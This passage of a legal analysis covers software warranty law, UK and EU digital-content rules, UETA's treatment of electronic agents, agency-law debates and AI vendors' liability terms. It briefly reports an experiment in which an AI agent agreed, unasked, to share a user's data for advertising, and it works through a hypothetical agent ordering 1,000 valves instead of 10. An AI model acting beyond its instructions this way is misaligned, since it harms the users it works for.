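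### What the licences contain

If shoppers ignore the terms, competition should do little to improve them, and evidence from software licences roughly fits that prediction. *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2008) compared 647 licences from many parts of the software industry. Companies with a large market share offered much the same terms as companies with a small one, and terms differed little between markets dominated by a few firms and markets with many competitors.

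This result undercuts the common complaint that monopolists impose the worst terms, and so casts doubt on judges' practice of considering a seller's market power when deciding whether a term is unconscionable. It also counts against Judge Easterbrook's position, because competition did not produce better terms either. In the earlier example, a monopolist and a small competitor would both disclaim warranties if nobody read the disclaimer.

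Another of her studies tested a fear raised by critics of UCITA, that sellers who withheld their terms until after payment would make those terms worse. Among 515 online software sellers, slightly more than half withheld their terms in this way, and their licences were no more one-sided than the others. Her explanation would be that nobody reads the terms in either case. The finding contradicts the fear that delay made the terms worse, but it doesn't answer the objection that buyers had not agreed to terms they first saw after paying.

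Nearly all of the 647 licences gave buyers less than Article 2's default rules would have, but not all went as far as the law allowed, which is some evidence that something restrains sellers. But among the 264 consumer licences that Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler studied, the average licence became more favourable to the seller between 2003 and 2010. Over that period, 39 per cent of the licences changed at least one term materially, and some changed as many as fourteen. The average licence also grew by several hundred words and remained about as hard to read as an article in a scientific journal. Younger, larger and growing firms, and firms with their own lawyers, changed their terms most readily.

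Sellers also used a term more often after courts became more willing to enforce it, and less often after courts became more hostile to it. So sellers' lawyers, rather than buyers, read these contracts closely, and they respond to how courts will treat a clause. A mandatory rule that judges applied would probably change what sellers do, whereas sellers can avoid a default by adding a sentence to the form. Virginia and Maryland adopted a merchantability warranty without the trade test that Gomulkiewicz blamed, and there is no sign that sellers stopped disclaiming it.

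### Watchdogs and reputation

The ALI's reporters conceded in the Principles that long forms would overload most people, and they did not expect disclosure to make everyone read them. They argued instead that consumer groups and journalists could find and publicise bad terms once they were posted, and that sellers who cared about their reputations would then behave better. In *Defending Disclosure in Software Licensing*, Hillman and O'Rourke also defended disclosure as essential to a legal system's legitimacy, because a person who has had a fair chance to read has some responsibility for the result. They added that businesses were more likely than consumers to read, and that posting a form costs little and distorts the market less than dictating its contents.

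In *Warranties and Disclaimers in the Electronic Age*, Hillman and Barakat (2009) examined Amazon's hundred best-selling software titles on one day in November 2007. For 34 titles, they found no licence on the seller's website. Removing upgrades and multi-user versions left 54, and for 53 of these the website made specific promises that the licence then disclaimed. Apple, for example, advertised that its Leopard operating system would run Windows on a Mac, but the licence warranted only the disc. Hillman and Barakat thought customers might eventually hear of such practices online even if they never read a licence, and that this prospect might be enough to stop sellers from engaging in them.

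Marotta-Wurgler replied that watchdogs already existed and shoppers ignored them too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was tracking changes in the terms of 56 prominent websites, and a free program scanned licences for worrying clauses. In the clickstream sample, no shopper had visited a page with information about licences. She also thought disclosure could do harm, because judges who believed buyers had a real chance to read the terms might become less willing to strike out abusive ones. Hillman had himself warned of this danger in 2006.

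Her evidence does not disprove the watchdog argument, because bad publicity can reach people through a newspaper or a friend. After a flaw in its Pentium chip became public in 1994, Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that the flaw was likely to affect them. After weeks of hostile coverage, it agreed on December 20 to replace the chips with no questions asked. Publicity rather than a contract term changed Intel's mind, and that publicity concerned a defect, which is easy to report. A disclaimer that every competitor also uses is not very newsworthy, so a seller has little reason to fear bad publicity about it.

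This is why the results on licences don't apply to section 3.05(b), the ALI's rule on known hidden defects. Few people care about clause 7 of a licence, but a reviewer would repeat a notice that a stock program may lose orders above 10,000 items, and a seller who expected that might spend the $2. Nobody has tested the idea, since no court has applied the section.

### Software quality and negotiated deals

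None of these studies measured whether the software worked. A company can disclaim everything and still fix its bugs quickly because it wants customers to buy the next version, as Hillman and Barakat believed most successful sellers did. A program with a generous warranty may still work badly. Learning whether warranties improve software would require comparing defect rates under different legal rules. UCITA might have allowed such a comparison, but sellers could disclaim its warranties as easily as Article 2's.

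The shoppers were also buying fairly cheap programs. The typical company in the 2011 sample sold its products for about $49, mostly to households and home offices. The data come from one month in 2007, but the view that people don't read standard forms has held up since then. *Defeating the Empire of Forms* (Hoffman 2023) still described it as widely believed, along with the view that the market for contract terms is broken. An AI system can now summarise a licence in seconds, so shoppers no longer need to spend eight or nine minutes reading it. But that doesn't give them a reason to ask for the summary, and few shoppers used the free scanning program either.

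A buyer with more at stake has more reason to read the licence. If the wholesaler thought there was a 5 per cent chance of losing $80,000, the expected loss would be $4,000, which would easily justify ten minutes of reading. But reading would not help if every stock program came with the same disclaimer and no seller would change it for a customer spending $6,000.

Larger customers can get sellers to change their terms. According to FindLaw's *Performance Warranties in Computer Contracts*, warranty clauses are among the terms that parties to computer contracts negotiate most often. A hospital group buying a $5 million records system will have lawyers who read every page, so a default rule can matter to it in a way that it doesn't to a household. If the law supplies a warranty, the vendor has to ask the hospital to give it up, and may have to offer a lower price or longer support in return.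 Otherwise the hospital has to ask for one. It is hard to say how much this difference matters in practice, because companies seldom publish these contracts and a sample of online licences contains none of them.

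## Software quality rules that became law in Britain and the European Union

Britain in 2015 and the European Union in 2019 enacted general rules on software quality that sellers cannot override with their standard terms. Both protect only consumers, meaning people buying for purposes outside their trade, so neither would help the plumbing wholesaler with its $6,000 stock program.

### A £60 download in Leeds

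Suppose a man in Leeds pays an online shop £60 to download a program for cataloguing his record collection. The shop promises room for 50,000 titles, but the program starts deleting entries at about 10,000.

The *Consumer Rights Act 2015* puts the program in its own category, "digital content", so the collector need not argue over whether it is goods or a service. If he paid for it, the contract automatically includes promises that it is of satisfactory quality, fits any particular purpose he made known to the shop, and matches the shop's description.

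Satisfactory quality means what a reasonable person would accept, given the description, the price and other circumstances such as advertising. The *Consumer Rights Act 2015* lists "freedom from minor defects" among the things that may count, but the government's explanatory notes say that a reasonable person might not expect a complex program to be free of bugs on release. A program that deletes a catalogue would fail this test on any reading. It also fails to match its description, and a clause making the licence the whole agreement cannot remove the figure of 50,000 from that description.

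The shop is not liable under the quality promise for a fault "specifically drawn to the consumer's attention" before the sale, or for one that a reasonable examination of a trial version would have revealed. Disclosure also protects the seller under section 3.05(b) of the ALI Principles, but the British rule does not depend on what the seller knew. The shop would be liable even if nobody had ever tested the program beyond 5,000 entries.

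The collector can demand a repair or replacement within a reasonable time. If that fails or is impossible, he can demand a price reduction of up to the full £60. If he proves within six months that the program is faulty, the law ordinarily presumes that the fault was there from the start. He cannot reject a download for a refund, because officials thought that digital content could not be returned "in any meaningful sense". If he had bought the program on a disc, he could have returned it within 30 days, because a disc counts as goods. He can also claim ordinary contract damages for foreseeable losses.

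If the program also wiped the photographs on his laptop, section 46 would require the shop to repair the damage or pay for it, provided that reasonable care would have prevented it. The rule covers free programs too, if a trader supplies them under a contract. The shop may limit this liability if the limit is fair.

Under section 47, a term that excludes or restricts the quality promises, or the remedies for breaking them, does not bind the consumer. The "as is" paragraph, the refund-only clause and the liability cap would therefore not bind the collector. But his claim is against the shop, and a separate click-through licence from the developer, whom he did not pay, is subject only to the general rules on unfair terms.

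### The European code that failed

The EU's first attempt was closer to UCITA. In October 2011 the European Commission proposed a Common European Sales Law of 186 articles, covering digital content as well as goods. It would be optional. A seller in a cross-border sale could offer it, and if the buyer accepted, it would replace the national contract law that otherwise applied.

The code also covered sales between businesses if one of them was small or medium-sized. Its quality rules were mandatory in consumer sales and mostly defaults between businesses. One article required a business to tell another about the product's main characteristics if staying silent would be contrary to good faith. That duty went further than section 3.05(b) because it covered things the seller ought to have known.

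Consumer groups feared that sellers would use the code to avoid more generous national laws, much as UCITA's critics had feared its choice-of-law rule. BEUC, the main European consumer lobby, opposed the code, as its *Legal guarantee rights* confirms. The European Parliament supported it, but the national governments, which vote in the Council, did not. In December 2014 the European Commission's *Commission Work Programme 2015* (2014) listed the code for replacement by a modified proposal in order to "fully unleash the potential of e-commerce". The following July, the European Commission's *Inception Impact Assessment* (2015) stated in a footnote that the code had found no majority in the Council.

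The new plan was narrower and compulsory. In that July paper, officials still listed "B2B contracts?" among the points to examine, but the proposal they published in December covered only consumers. According to the European Parliament's summary, it also dropped the optional regime and the comprehensive set of rules. Small businesses therefore lost both the quality rules and the duty of disclosure.

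### What Directive 2019/770 requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers digital content and digital services. Member states had to write its rules into national law and could make them stricter or weaker only where the directive allowed it. The rules had to apply from January 1, 2022. Britain had left the EU by then and kept its own act.

If the collector lived in Lyon, his program would have to match the contract, including the promised capacity and any purpose he had stated and the seller had accepted. It would also have to meet an objective standard, meaning it must be fit for the purposes such programs normally serve and have the qualities a consumer may reasonably expect.

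The 2015 draft applied the objective standard only where the contract did not clearly set its own. A seller could have written a low standard into its form contract, which would have worked much like a disclaimer. The final text applies both the contract's standard and the objective one. To depart from the objective standard, the seller must tell the consumer that a particular characteristic falls short of it, and the consumer must accept this expressly and separately, so one click accepting the whole licence would not be enough.

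The directive also requires sellers to supply updates, including security updates, that keep the program up to standard. The duty lasts for the length of a subscription or, after a single purchase, for as long as a consumer may reasonably expect. The abandoned code provided only that a program was not faulty merely because a newer version existed. Section 3.05(b) did not cover faults that a seller discovered after the sale, but the directive would require the seller to fix them. The British act does not require sellers to issue updates. It requires only that a program still meet the quality rules after any modification the contract allows.

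If a fault appears within a year of a single purchase, the seller must prove that the program was sound when supplied. For a subscription, the seller bears that burden for the whole contract. This rule is weaker than the draft, which set no time limit. The consumer can ask for a repair, then for a lower price or, unless the fault is minor, an end to the contract. Whether the consumer can also recover other losses depends on national law, because legislators removed the draft's limited right to damages.

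Most of these rules are mandatory. They also cover services that people get in exchange for personal data instead of money, though free open-source software is generally exempt.

### A security duty enforced by regulators

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation adopted in October 2024, imposes public-law duties on manufacturers of hardware and software, whatever their contracts say. They must design their products securely, sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and deal with new vulnerabilities for a support period of normally at least five years. Regulators can fine them up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. The regulation entered into force on December 10, 2024. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026, and most of the other duties apply from December 11, 2027.

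The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is the closest rule in force to section 3.05(b), but it covers only security flaws, and a stock program that loses orders may be secure. The ban is stricter in one respect, because a seller cannot satisfy it by disclosing the flaw. It also protects business customers. It does not give the buyer a warranty claim, and a separate directive on product liability covers injuries and damaged property.

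### Why these rules passed

British software companies objected to the new rules. In the government's 2012 consultation, the vast majority of business respondents opposed a right to reject faulty downloads, while every consumer group that answered wanted one, according to the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' summary, *Consumer Rights Bill* (2013). A group of lawyers for Britain's largest listed companies warned that liability could discourage businesses from making apps, according to Out-Law's *Liability concerns stemming from consumer law reforms could lead to fewer business*.

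The argument continued in the House of Lords in October 2014, when Lord Clement-Jones objected that "satisfactory quality" was too open to interpretation for something like complex internet security software (Hansard, *Consumer Rights Bill Debate*, 2014). The same day, Lord Stevenson, for the Labour opposition, moved an amendment to give buyers of digital content the same rights as buyers of goods.

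The companies succeeded in keeping the right to reject out of the act, at least for downloads. They did not get the words "minor defects" removed, but the government agreed to a parliamentary committee's request that the explanatory notes say this test depends on reasonable expectations. The companies bargained hard over these details, but there was little dispute over the principle, since nearly all business respondents agreed that the law was unclear and that digital content needed its own category.

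American publishers had less reason to settle than companies in Britain, because if negotiations failed they could keep disclaiming warranties under Article 2. British shops had been unable to exclude the quality rules on goods in consumer sales since 1973. If the new law had failed, a court might have decided that a program was goods, which would have given buyers both mandatory quality rights and the right to reject the program. The consultation summary records no company making this calculation, but it probably explains more of the difference between the two countries than anything else. The British rules were mandatory because their drafters were extending a mandatory law, whereas the American drafters were extending default rules that contracts could override.

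Sellers in the EU faced a similar prospect. By July 2015 Britain and the Netherlands had legislated on digital content, and Ireland was preparing to. The Commission put the cost of checking foreign consumer law at about €9,000 for each country a business exported to, so a single mandatory law would cost sellers less than several different ones. Differences between American states mattered less to sellers, because they could disclaim warranties in nearly every state.

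Large business customers did UCITA the most damage in the state legislatures, and such companies have little reason to fight a law that covers only consumers. Business groups were partly responsible for that limit in Britain. When the parliamentary committee asked the government to consider treating small firms as consumers, the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Consumer Rights Bill* (2014) noted in reply that every business group responding to a 2008 review had preferred to keep the distinction. But a consumer-only UCITA would still have had to satisfy consumer groups, which objected to its contents.

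Consumer groups have more reason to support mandatory rules than optional ones. BEUC opposed the optional code but wanted strong rules on digital content. The EU experience is the closest thing to a test of the two approaches, because the same institutions rejected an optional code and then passed a mandatory directive within eight years. The comparison is imperfect because the directive was also much shorter and left out business buyers. Mandatory rules also provoke opposition from sellers, as Microsoft's letter about section 3.05(b) showed.

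Having one legislature made enactment much easier. A British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, and this one had published an estimate that the digital rules would bring net benefits of £219.6 million over ten years. The EU has many more parties to satisfy, but a member state that loses the vote must still apply the law and cannot shield its residents the way Iowa did with its bomb-shelter law.

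The Commission also sponsored the code that failed, so a powerful sponsor was not enough. UCITA's enactment in Virginia and Maryland showed that a sponsor does not guarantee good terms for buyers either. The United States Congress can also make mandatory warranty rules, and in 1975 it barred companies that give written warranties on consumer products from disclaiming the implied ones. The ULC never took its software rules to Congress because it drafts state laws.

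### Cases, reviews and AI subscriptions

There is little evidence of how well these rules work, and nobody has shown that they have reduced faults in software sold to Europeans. Reported judgments on the British quality rules for digital content seem to be rare, which is unsurprising when a typical claim is worth £60 and small-claims decisions usually go unpublished. *Article 25* of the directive required the Commission to review it by June 12, 2024, but no resulting report is known. The Commission published a large review of consumer law that autumn, which led to its plans for a Digital Fairness Act, but that review covered three other directives, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes results of Digital Fairness Fitness Check* (2024).

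The rules probably still cover many AI services. The British notes say that the digital-content chapter applies to software that runs remotely, because some content always reaches the customer's device. When a customer sends data to the seller's servers and gets content back, the quality rules apply to what arrives "on each occasion", which could mean every answer from a paid chatbot.

One wrong answer from a chatbot would probably not breach the act, because a reasonable person knows that chatbots make mistakes. But if the collector subscribes to an AI agent whose seller says it can buy records on his instructions, and it repeatedly orders the wrong ones, the agent does not match its description. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" is probably too vague to draw that fault to his attention. He could claim his foreseeable losses as damages, and a liability cap in the terms would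 not bind him.

The seller's best argument is that it supplied a service. British law requires only reasonable care and skill from a service provider, and the government rejected the committee's proposal for a standard based on results. An agent that shops for someone looks much like a service, even though it is software. No court is known to have decided whether the law treats it as one. The EU directive avoids the question by applying the same tests to digital services and digital content. It would also cover a free chatbot whose provider uses customers' personal data for its own purposes, such as advertising.

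The act may also cover foreign sellers. Trading Standards (2015), the British local enforcement service, warned businesses that the act could apply to any trader marketing digital content to consumers in the UK.

### The business buyer

If the wholesaler were in Leeds, it would have none of these rights. The law firm Penningtons explains in *Consumer rights* that a consumer under the act is an individual acting wholly or mainly outside their trade, so a company can never qualify. A self-employed plumber buying invoicing software would not qualify either.

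The wholesaler would have to rely on the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, under which a judge can refuse to enforce an unreasonable exclusion or cap in a seller's standard form. The Act has helped some business buyers. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a council lost over £1 million after faulty software overstated the number of local taxpayers. The courts refused to enforce the supplier's £100,000 cap, partly because the supplier was insured for £50 million. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap at the contract price, about £100,000, against a claim for several million. It thought that experienced businesses with similar bargaining power were the best judges of whether their contract was fair.

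That test still protects a business customer better than unconscionability does under Article 2, but a seller can often avoid it by choosing foreign law. If Californian law governed the wholesaler's licence, the 1977 act would normally apply only if the seller had chosen that law mainly to evade the act.

The EU directive's preamble leaves member states free to extend its protection to start-ups and other small businesses. A small firm's rights therefore depend on whether its country has done so and on how far the courts there police standard terms in contracts between businesses, as German courts do.

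## The rules on electronic agents that were enacted

The ULC approved two acts on electronic business at its meeting in Denver in July 1999. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted one of them, UCITA. The other, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is now law in every state except New York. It allows contracts by email, through websites and between computers, and it settles who must honour a contract that a program made without anyone reviewing it. It contains no rules on the quality of what the parties buy and sell.

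### Why this act passed

A ULC committee began drafting UETA in 1997, working from a model law that a United Nations commission had adopted the year before. Gabriel (2000), who sat on the committee, writes in *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* that the main issue was the act's scope, and that once the members agreed on it, drafting the individual provisions was "remarkably easy". They made the act procedural, so that electronic records and signatures would satisfy legal requirements for paper and ink but contract law would otherwise stay the same.

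*Despatches from the Front* (Winn and Pullen, 1999) reports that the committee dropped presumptions in early drafts that would have given extra legal weight to the more secure kinds of signature, over strong objections from some observers. The paper also gives the section on electronic agents as an example of what the committee removed, but that section remains in the approved act as section 14.

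In *E-Commerce Provisions in the UCITA and UETA*, Kaner reported that UETA was much less controversial than UCITA. Kaner, who had attended meetings on both acts, thought the UETA committee had examined its electronic-commerce rules much more carefully than the UCITA committee had. UETA applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, and it leaves the choice of law and the fairness of standard terms to other law. Publishers, insurers and librarians therefore had little to dispute. By December 2000, 23 states had enacted it.

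Congress passed a federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act, in June 2000. It bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent was involved in making it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define attribution. A state that has enacted UETA can generally apply it instead of E-SIGN, so E-SIGN's condition matters most in New York, which has not enacted UETA. New York's own signature law does not mention electronic agents, and the law firm Proskauer expects the state's courts to look to E-SIGN and perhaps to UETA for guidance.

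### Who must honour the program's contract

UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or similar automated tool that takes a step on its own, or answers electronic messages, with no person checking what it does. The drafters had order-taking websites and stock systems in mind, but the definition easily covers an AI agent that buys valves.

Section 14 covers how contracts are formed. Under the text reproduced in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent and a person can also form one, for example when a shopper orders from a website. A buyer therefore cannot argue that there was no contract because no human intended one. The drafters explained in the official comments that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

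Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person "if it was the act of the person", and the comments extend this to the acts of a person's electronic agent, which they call the person's tool. One of their examples is a computer programmed to order goods when stock reaches a certain level. Gabriel calls section 9 a "modest rule" because it covers only whether a person's acts caused the record and leaves intention to other law. On that reading, an order from the plumbing wholesaler's AI agent is the wholesaler's order because the wholesaler put the agent to work.

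The phrase "programing and use" is harder to apply to AI agents. In 1999 the company that used a stock system had usually also decided when it should reorder, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the developer that trained it, the deployer that configured it and the user who typed the request, and these three may want different things. Proskauer gives the example of a developer that builds its tool to prefer a particular shop even when other shops offer better value. Under UETA's prefatory note, the actions of such machines "will bind the user of the machine" despite this conflict.

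Under UCITA, which covered software and digital information, anyone who selected an electronic agent was bound by what it did, even if no one had reviewed it. But if two electronic agents had made the contract, a court could grant relief where the result came from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like". UETA has no such provision. A Virginia business whose agent mistakenly bought 1,000 software licences instead of 10 from another electronic agent could therefore invoke this power, but a business whose agent bought too many valves could not.

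### The defences in the 1999 memorandum

UETA's drafters were warned in 1999 that programs might not do what their users wanted, according to an unsigned article by TinyFish, a company that builds AI web agents. The article says a working group sent them a preliminary memorandum, which proposed treating an agent's operations as the user's acts but keeping defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The article describes the memorandum in a single sentence and no other account is easy to find, so it is unclear who wrote it or how the drafters replied. The act includes none of the four as a separate defence.

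Other provisions have some of the same effects. If a hacker took over the wholesaler's agent and ordered valves, the wholesaler could argue under section 9 that the order was not its act. According to the comments, buyers are likely to make this claim, and sellers are likely to answer with evidence from their security procedures. Kaner thought this was better than the draft of UCITA he compared it with, under which a customer could face unlimited liability if a thief copied their digital signature key. UETA also preserves the ordinary law of mistake, which applies when an agent malfunctions.

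The other two defences have no equivalent in the act. The drafters did foresee unpredictable operation. They assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its "preset programming", but added that artificial intelligence might produce agents able "to act autonomously, and not just automatically". They wrote that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. That is little help, because the definition already covers AI agents but doesn't settle whether the user must pay for something it neither asked for nor expected.

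### Ten valves or a thousand

Suppose the wholesaler is in Ohio and tells its AI agent to buy 10 valves at $40 each. The agent instead orders 1,000 from a distributor's website, and the site's software accepts the order. The bill is $40,000 instead of $400, and the wholesaler notices the mistake when the truck arrives.

A contract exists because section 14 allows two programs to make one. The order is the wholesaler's act under section 9 because the agent is the wholesaler's tool. To avoid paying, the wholesaler needs a rule about errors.

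Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets a person undo an order if the seller's system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, but only if that person made the error while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". If the wholesaler's purchasing clerk had typed 1,000 instead of 10 on the distributor's site, and the site had shown no confirmation page, she could have undone the order. She would have had to notify the distributor promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the valves, and not have used any of them. UCITA offered a similar defence only to consumers. Section 10 does not cover the AI agent's own errors. Under the comments, an error by an electronic agent is a "system error", governed by the law of mistake.

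Some recent guides interpret the rule more generously. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, written for a Stanford law and technology centre, tell companies that customers may reverse a shopping agent's mistakes if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes much the same view. If they are right, users have a valuable protection, because UETA does not allow contracts to remove it. But the text is against them, because the wholesaler did not make the error itself and its own agent is not "of another person". The argument is stronger when the seller supplies the agent. The section would apply if the clerk had typed the wrong number into the distributor's own shopping assistant.

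Another part of section 10 applies if the parties have agreed on a procedure for catching errors, which few buyers have done with a website. Suppose the wholesaler and the distributor had agreed to confirm any order above 100 valves by phone. If the wholesaler did its part but the distributor skipped the call, the wholesaler could avoid the order.

That leaves the law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood set out the usual test for a mistake by one party. The mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract, it must make the deal materially worse for the mistaken party, and that party must not bear the risk of it. Also, either the other side must have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

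The first two conditions are easy to meet here, but the third is harder because the wholesaler chose to let a program place orders without a spending limit. A judge might well decide that the wholesaler took the risk of a wrong order. If the distributor's terms make all orders final, the agent has probably accepted that term. AI agents do accept things their users never asked for. TinyFish describes an experiment in which researchers told an agent to subscribe to a creator on a mock website, and it also agreed to share the user's data for advertising because it had concluded that the step was required.

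The fourth condition depends on what the distributor could see. If the wholesaler had bought about 10 valves a month for three years, an order for 1,000 should have looked odd. If the wholesaler was a new customer, the distributor had no reason to question the order, since plenty of businesses buy 1,000 valves. It is also unclear what a seller has reason to know when its side of the deal is automated too. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered that question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. The judges asked what the programmer had known, because a deterministic program does only what its programmer wrote it to do, and they upheld the trades. They limited that reasoning to deterministic programs, so it gives little guidance on AI agents.

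The wholesaler's chances are best if it discovers the order before the distributor ships anything, because a judge can then cancel the contract at little cost to the distributor. Once the valves have arrived, the wholesaler will probably have to pay for them or negotiate. If the distributor took back 990 valves and charged a 20 per cent restocking fee, the mistake would cost the wholesaler $7,920 plus freight.

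UETA therefore protects the distributor, which is reasonable because the distributor could not see the instructions and the wholesaler chose the agent. But the wholesaler may have had no practical way of preventing the error either. The deployer could have added a confirmation step, and the developer could have trained the model to read quantities more reliably. UETA requires the wholesaler to pay the distributor, but neither UETA nor E-SIGN determines whether the deployer or the developer must reimburse the wholesaler. According to Proskauer, the dispute between the user and the vendor usually comes first, and the user may then try to recover from the developer. The outcome of that second dispute depends first on the contract for the AI service.

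### Agency law as an alternative

Suppose a new clerk at the wholesaler, told to buy 10 valves, had ordered 1,000. The distributor could probably still enforce the order, because the wholesaler had put the clerk in a position where she appeared to have authority to buy valves. But the clerk would have disobeyed her instructions and in principle would owe the wholesaler for its loss. The law of agency governs both the relationship between the principal (here the wholesaler) and outsiders and the relationship between the principal and the agent. UETA covers only the first, so some scholars want to treat AI agents as agents in the legal sense.

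Deborah DeMott, reporter for the ALI's current restatement of agency law, rejects this in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). According to Mik's review, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), DeMott regards such a system as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". An agency relationship requires the consent of two persons, and the agent owes duties of loyalty and can be liable for losses. A program has no legal capacity and no money, so the wholesaler's claim against it would be worthless.

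Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, reach the same conclusion. They cite an example in the ALI's restatement in which a child with permission to use the internet can bind a parent by shopping online, but the computer cannot be the parent's agent because it is not a person. Part of their argument was that existing systems had no true autonomy, which looks weaker now that AI agents carry out long tasks on their own. DeMott's argument avoids this problem because she holds that a tool's ability to work independently does not affect its legal status. Legislatures could change that status. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested registering autonomous robots and requiring insurance for them, which would at least have provided some money to claim.

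Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whom Seng and Tan quote, took the opposing view. They argued that a program acts as a legal agent does when it makes choices its user might not have made, so the law should ask what authority the user gave it. This could help the wholesaler, because a principal need not honour a purchase if the agent had no authority to make it and the seller had no good reason to believe it did. That is the "lack of authority" defence from the 1999 memorandum. If the law treats the program as a tool, the wholesaler has to rely on mistake instead.

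The difference may be small in practice, because both routes depend heavily on what the distributor had reason to believe. New payment protocols described by the Future of Privacy Forum could make that easier to prove, because they show a seller how much an AI agent may do for its user. If the agent's credentials showed a limit of $500 per order, a distributor that accepted a $40,000 order could hardly claim to have been misled.

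DeMott thinks apparent authority could still be useful when a company presents an AI system to outsiders as acting on its behalf. Mik doubts the doctrine is needed, since the user of a tool is already responsible for it. She also doubts that customers see the company and its system as separate, because someone talking to Amazon's shopping bot probably thinks of it as Amazon.

Treating AI systems as legal agents could also hurt their users. The law normally treats a principal as knowing whatever its agent learns that is relevant to the job. If the wholesaler's agent had read a notice on an obscure web page that a stock program loses orders above 10,000 items, the seller could argue that the wholesaler bought the program knowing of the fault. DeMott sees some benefit in this rule, because it could save outsiders from having to prove what a company knew. Mik is more cautious, because it is hard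 to extract what a neural network "knows".

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin use the word "agent" more loosely in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that because programs have no intentions, the law should apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, to the people and companies that design and use them. Contract law largely does this already, because it depends on what each party appears to agree to rather than on private thoughts. A company that lets an AI agent negotiate for it therefore cannot escape the contract by saying it did not know what the agent was doing. For the valves, the result is the same as under UETA. The reasonable care standard could also apply to the developer, but the economic loss rule would be an obstacle to a tort claim for a purely financial loss.

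In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, focus on preventing the loss rather than deciding who is liable for it. They treat agency law as a "specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and look for technical ways to meet it. Much online commerce runs through APIs, which are fixed sets of requests that one company's computers will accept from another's. An agent that orders through an API can do only what the API allows, so the distributor's system could refuse any order above 100 valves from an unknown customer. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train models to put the user's interests first, as the duty of loyalty requires of human agents, and to have agents explain their plans so that users can stop bad ones.

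These measures would probably stop many orders like the one for 1,000 valves, and they are cheaper than a lawsuit. But an agent that operates an ordinary web page the way a person does may never use the API. The measures also don't require anyone to pay when they fail.

### Moffatt and Mobley

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is often cited in this debate. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a man booking flights after his grandmother's death that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare once he had booked. The airline then refused him the refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and treated it as part of the airline's website.

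The ruling was about negligent advice, so it did not decide when a program's promise creates a contract. It also did not test a disclaimer, because the airline referred to its conditions of carriage but did not give the tribunal the relevant part. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada said it would comply. Moffatt was a customer dealing with a company's own software, so his position was closer to the distributor's than to the wholesaler's.

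In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court in San Francisco, Derek Mobley claims that Workday's hiring software discriminated by race, age and disability. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with the software, and that all of them rejected him. In July 2024 the judge let the main claims go ahead because employers had allegedly handed part of their hiring decisions to Workday, which could make it their agent under the discrimination statutes. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Both rulings were preliminary, and no court seems to have decided yet whether the software discriminated.

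The agent in *Mobley* is Workday, a company with legal capacity and assets, rather than its program. The wholesaler might try the same reasoning against the firm that sells it the purchasing service. If that firm had agreed to buy valves on the wholesaler's behalf and under its control, the firm could be the wholesaler's legal agent, with a duty to follow instructions. The order for 1,000 would then breach that duty. Stern and Greenwood advise companies that provide shopping agents to consider carefully whether they want this role. *Mobley* does not establish such a duty, because the judge was interpreting statutes that protect job applicants, and the employers were not asking Workday for their money back.

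## What sellers of AI agents promise and who pays for a loss

When an AI agent places a wrong order, the user usually has to pay the supplier. Whether the user can recover the money from the agent's seller depends first on the contract between them. The large developers' published standard contracts reuse most of the wording that software publishers relied on in the 1990s and add clauses about what agents do.

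### Terms for individuals

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on January 1 and cover individual users outside Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI supplies ChatGPT "as is", disclaims merchantability by name, and excludes liability for lost profits and other indirect losses. It caps its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service over the previous 12 months, so someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240.

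OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make individual and business users responsible for the actions its agents take on their behalf, including purchases. Users must also give clear instructions, set limits and review what the agent does. If a purchase goes wrong, they must promptly raise the error with their bank or payment provider.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in effect since October 8 of that year, caps the company's liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater, which is $120 for someone paying $20 a month. Users accept responsibility for all "Actions", meaning things the AI does for them, and acknowledge that these may not "operate as you intended". They also agree to cover Anthropic's losses from their use of the service, which OpenAI asks only of organisations. Anthropic says it put the disclaimer in capitals "to make sure that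 you see it", and Article 2 also requires such disclaimers to be conspicuous. The drafting is less careful elsewhere, since one paragraph excludes liability for every kind of damage and the next allows liability up to the cap.

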